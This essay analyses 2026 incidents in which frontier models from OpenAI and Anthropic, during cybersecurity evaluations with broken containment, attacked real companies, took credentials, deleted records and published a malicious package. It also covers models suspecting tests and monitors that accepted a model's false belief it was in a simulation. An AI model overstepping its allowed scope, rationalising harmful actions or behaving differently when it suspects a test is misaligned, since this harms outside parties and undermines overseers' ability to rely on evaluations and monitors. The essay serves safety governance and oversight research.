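The companies describe most of these incidents in their own statements. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* covers the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three of the others, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates frontier models.

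| Disclosed | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI models | They compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure |
| 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| 30 July | Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's live database |
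| 30 July | An internal Anthropic model | It broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real |
| 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 | In 9 of the UK institute's 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations |
| 9 September | An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems in January 2026 |

All the models were doing cybersecurity exercises, and none had the usual cyber safeguards. In Anthropic's own tests, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the test environments, knew that a misconfiguration had left access open. The UK institute had turned internet access on deliberately, which was its normal practice at the time.

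Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs harmed outsiders, or about 1 in 23,500, compared with about 1 in 5 at the UK institute. The tests differed, but differences in exposure probably explain much of the gap, since most of Anthropic's runs may never have touched an outside system. Anthropic's larger number of runs is weak evidence of what a model does once it has access and can't finish its task.

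The safeguards may also have failed for the same reason. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at the three companies involved the same supplier. If one supplier builds test environments for several developers, its mistakes can undermine ratings at all of them.

### What Anthropic had known

Anthropic had already recorded milder forms of the behaviour. In early 2026, it reported that Opus 4.6 had sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and had aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal use. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the overall rating as "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Mythos Preview had searched for user credentials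 in a way that Anthropic later called reckless. Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and found reasons to justify it.

These overall ratings covered catastrophic risk. The incidents killed nobody and did limited damage, so they don't prove the ratings wrong. But the February rating, at least, lacked important evidence, because Anthropic didn't find out until August that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

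The safety of Anthropic's tests depended on containment, which failed. The company explained in July that it runs such tests without its product safeguards to measure what the model can do, and that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". This assumption of use would have been more useful as a check before each run.

The UK institute's test had no internet block and the cyber safeguards were off, so the test relied heavily on the model staying within the exercise. The model went outside the exercise in about a fifth of the runs.

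The August report also disclosed that a safeguard besides containment had been missing, as The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the 133 million contractor chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

### An operational failure or a tolerated tendency

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Considerable evidence supports this. The models had been told to attack a target and wrongly told that they were offline, and they had no list of systems that were off limits. They kept working on the exercise and showed no sign of pursuing goals of their own. The incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its released products would have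 blocked the attacks.

By September, after more analysis, Anthropic had changed its assessment of the models and now described two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue even if the task could cause harm.

The best evidence comes from the Mythos 5 run that published the malicious package. Anthropic showed the tool output from the run, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions. It seems that the model could recognise the real internet but had stopped assessing the evidence fairly.

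Anthropic then edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When extra signs of a real system were added just before the model committed to its plan, the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%. It gave up that route only when a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

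A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. This is discouraging for anyone who lists "the system prompt forbids it" as a safeguard, because an agent may take hundreds of turns after reading its instructions.

These experiments are limited because the edited transcripts contained the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it, and because other language models graded most of the results. The UK institute's test is harder to dismiss because nobody had misconfigured its internet access.

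Each reading is right about part of the risk. In Anthropic's formula, the open connection raised the share of harm that nothing prevented, and the models' recklessness made harmful acts likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues that earlier system cards had described. In September, Anthropic wrote that the incidents had led it to reconsider how much harm these known faults can cause.

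The incidents don't fit neatly into Anthropic's categories, because Anthropic knew the form of the misbehaviour but not its degree. A rating for "mild recklessness" would be technically correct but give little warning of incidents like these. A useful entry would also include an estimate of how far the behaviour might go if the model had more time and access. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a small bad decision to lead to many others.

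Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. That is plausible for attacks on other companies, but less reassuring about recklessness in general, since PocketOS's agent was doing routine work when it deleted the production database.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A reviewer who sees only the report can judge whether its claims support the rating, but can't check whether the sandboxes were closed.

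METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research too fast for people to manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Both judgements can be right because an early warning has to come while the risk is still low, so a developer shouldn't treat a low risk rating as proof that its models haven't crossed a warning threshold.

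METR has a separate agreement to investigate the incidents themselves, which Anthropic announced on 9 September, before either review came out. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI announced something similar in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside groups that will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

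### OpenAI's ratings, pauses and safety cases

OpenAI's best-known ratings concern what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026).

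A capability class mostly measures how much harm a model could do. It doesn't measure how likely the model is to misuse the ability unprompted, which was the main problem in the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody had told the models to carry it out. The attack also began during internal testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk process to models in external use, but to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

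In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

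OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed on 28 September. It proposes requiring developers to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability makes models harder to predict than an aircraft or a reactor. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

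In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a process that includes safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Both moves change the deployment context, so they are sensible times to reconsider earlier ratings. Google DeepMind's earlier safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro focused on what the finished model couldn't do, while OpenAI's guidelines start during training, when its own incidents occurred.

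OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment, which is better than trusting a configuration file. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But someone has to give the order, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident, so faster detection would probably reduce the harm more than a faster stop.

### Results from models that suspect a test

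Later models misbehaved less often in tests. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. Help Net Security reported in November that, in a different test, Mythos 5.2 had used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox for that test. It rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

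The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, but Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suspicion matters because a test rate combines two different rates. If the model is suspicious in a share s of scenarios, then:

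Test rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

Suppose for illustration that both published figures applied to the same test, with s = 0.96 and a test rate of 3.1%. If the model never misbehaved while suspicious, its rate in the remaining scenarios would be 0.031 ÷ 0.04, or about 78%. If it misbehaved equally often whether or not it was suspicious, that rate would be 3.1%. The total alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

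Looking only at runs where the model doesn't mention suspecting a test helps, but there are few of them. In 1,000 scenarios there would be 40, and even if the model behaved well in all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 7%. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down.

Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In Anthropic's simulated incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Mythos 5 said much the same while it was attacking real systems. A model that often thinks it is in a test may be careful because it expects to be watched, but it may also be careless because it thinks nothing is real. That carelessness is especially dangerous if containment fails, because the model then treats real companies as part of the test.

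A model's mistaken belief that its environment is simulated can defeat monitoring. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact to look for reckless behaviour. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitors would have repeated the model's mistake, so a rating shouldn't treat the model and the monitor as independent safeguards. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

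### The European Commission and the research exemption

By mid-October, The Next Web had reported that the European Commission was asking Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic intended its tests to stay inside a simulation, and OpenAI's controls were meant to isolate its models. A dispute could therefore arise over whether a test that accidentally reaches a real company still counts as research.

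The answer is easier for a safety engineer, because exposure depends on what the system actually came into contact with, regardless of what its testers had planned, and the affected companies had not agreed to take part. But regulators also have reason to be careful, since heavy duties on pre-release testing could discourage the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. A narrower duty to verify that tests are isolated and to report any contact with outside systems would avoid much of that problem.

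### Keeping a rating current after release

Anthropic could investigate its incidents months later because it had kept the transcripts. Its first search missed a set of runs with internet access. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

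The affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions, so waiting for complaints would not have worked. A log that supports re-rating should record at least:

- the model version, scaffold and permissions;
- every outside system that the model contacted, even if the configuration said it was offline;
- which safeguards were actually running;
- any sign that the model suspected a test;
- forbidden attempts, including those that a safeguard blocked.

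Blocked attempts give much earlier warning than completed harm. Suppose an agent makes one forbidden attempt in every 1,000 runs, and safeguards block 99% of those attempts. In 20,000 runs, we would expect about 20 attempts and 0.2 harmful outcomes. If the agent began making attempts ten times as often, we would expect about 200 attempts but only two harmful outcomes, which a company could easily dismiss as bad luck.

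By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Nobody can do a full re-rating for each one. But companies should always reopen a rating when a known behaviour reaches an outside system, or when a safeguard that the rating relies on turns out to be off.

Companies also need to decide who can reopen a rating. At OpenAI, automated monitoring, employees and users can flag an incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI formally reviews its governance framework at least once a year, which is too slow for individual ratings when new models appear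 every few months.

It should be easier to reopen a rating than to close it again. Anyone who can report an incident should be able to mark the rating as in doubt, but nobody responsible for the launch date should confirm the old rating. A Boeing engineer asked whether a slow pilot response should raise a hazard's rating to catastrophic, but the rating stayed the same. Outside reviewers can help if someone calls them in. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

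While a rating is in doubt, the safest default is to return to the last setting in which the evidence still holds. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of internet access. For a deployed agent, it may be enough to revoke its credentials, cut its network access or require approval for each action, so that customers keep part of the service. The restriction should stay until someone has retested the failed condition, because a pause with a fixed end date can run out before that happens.
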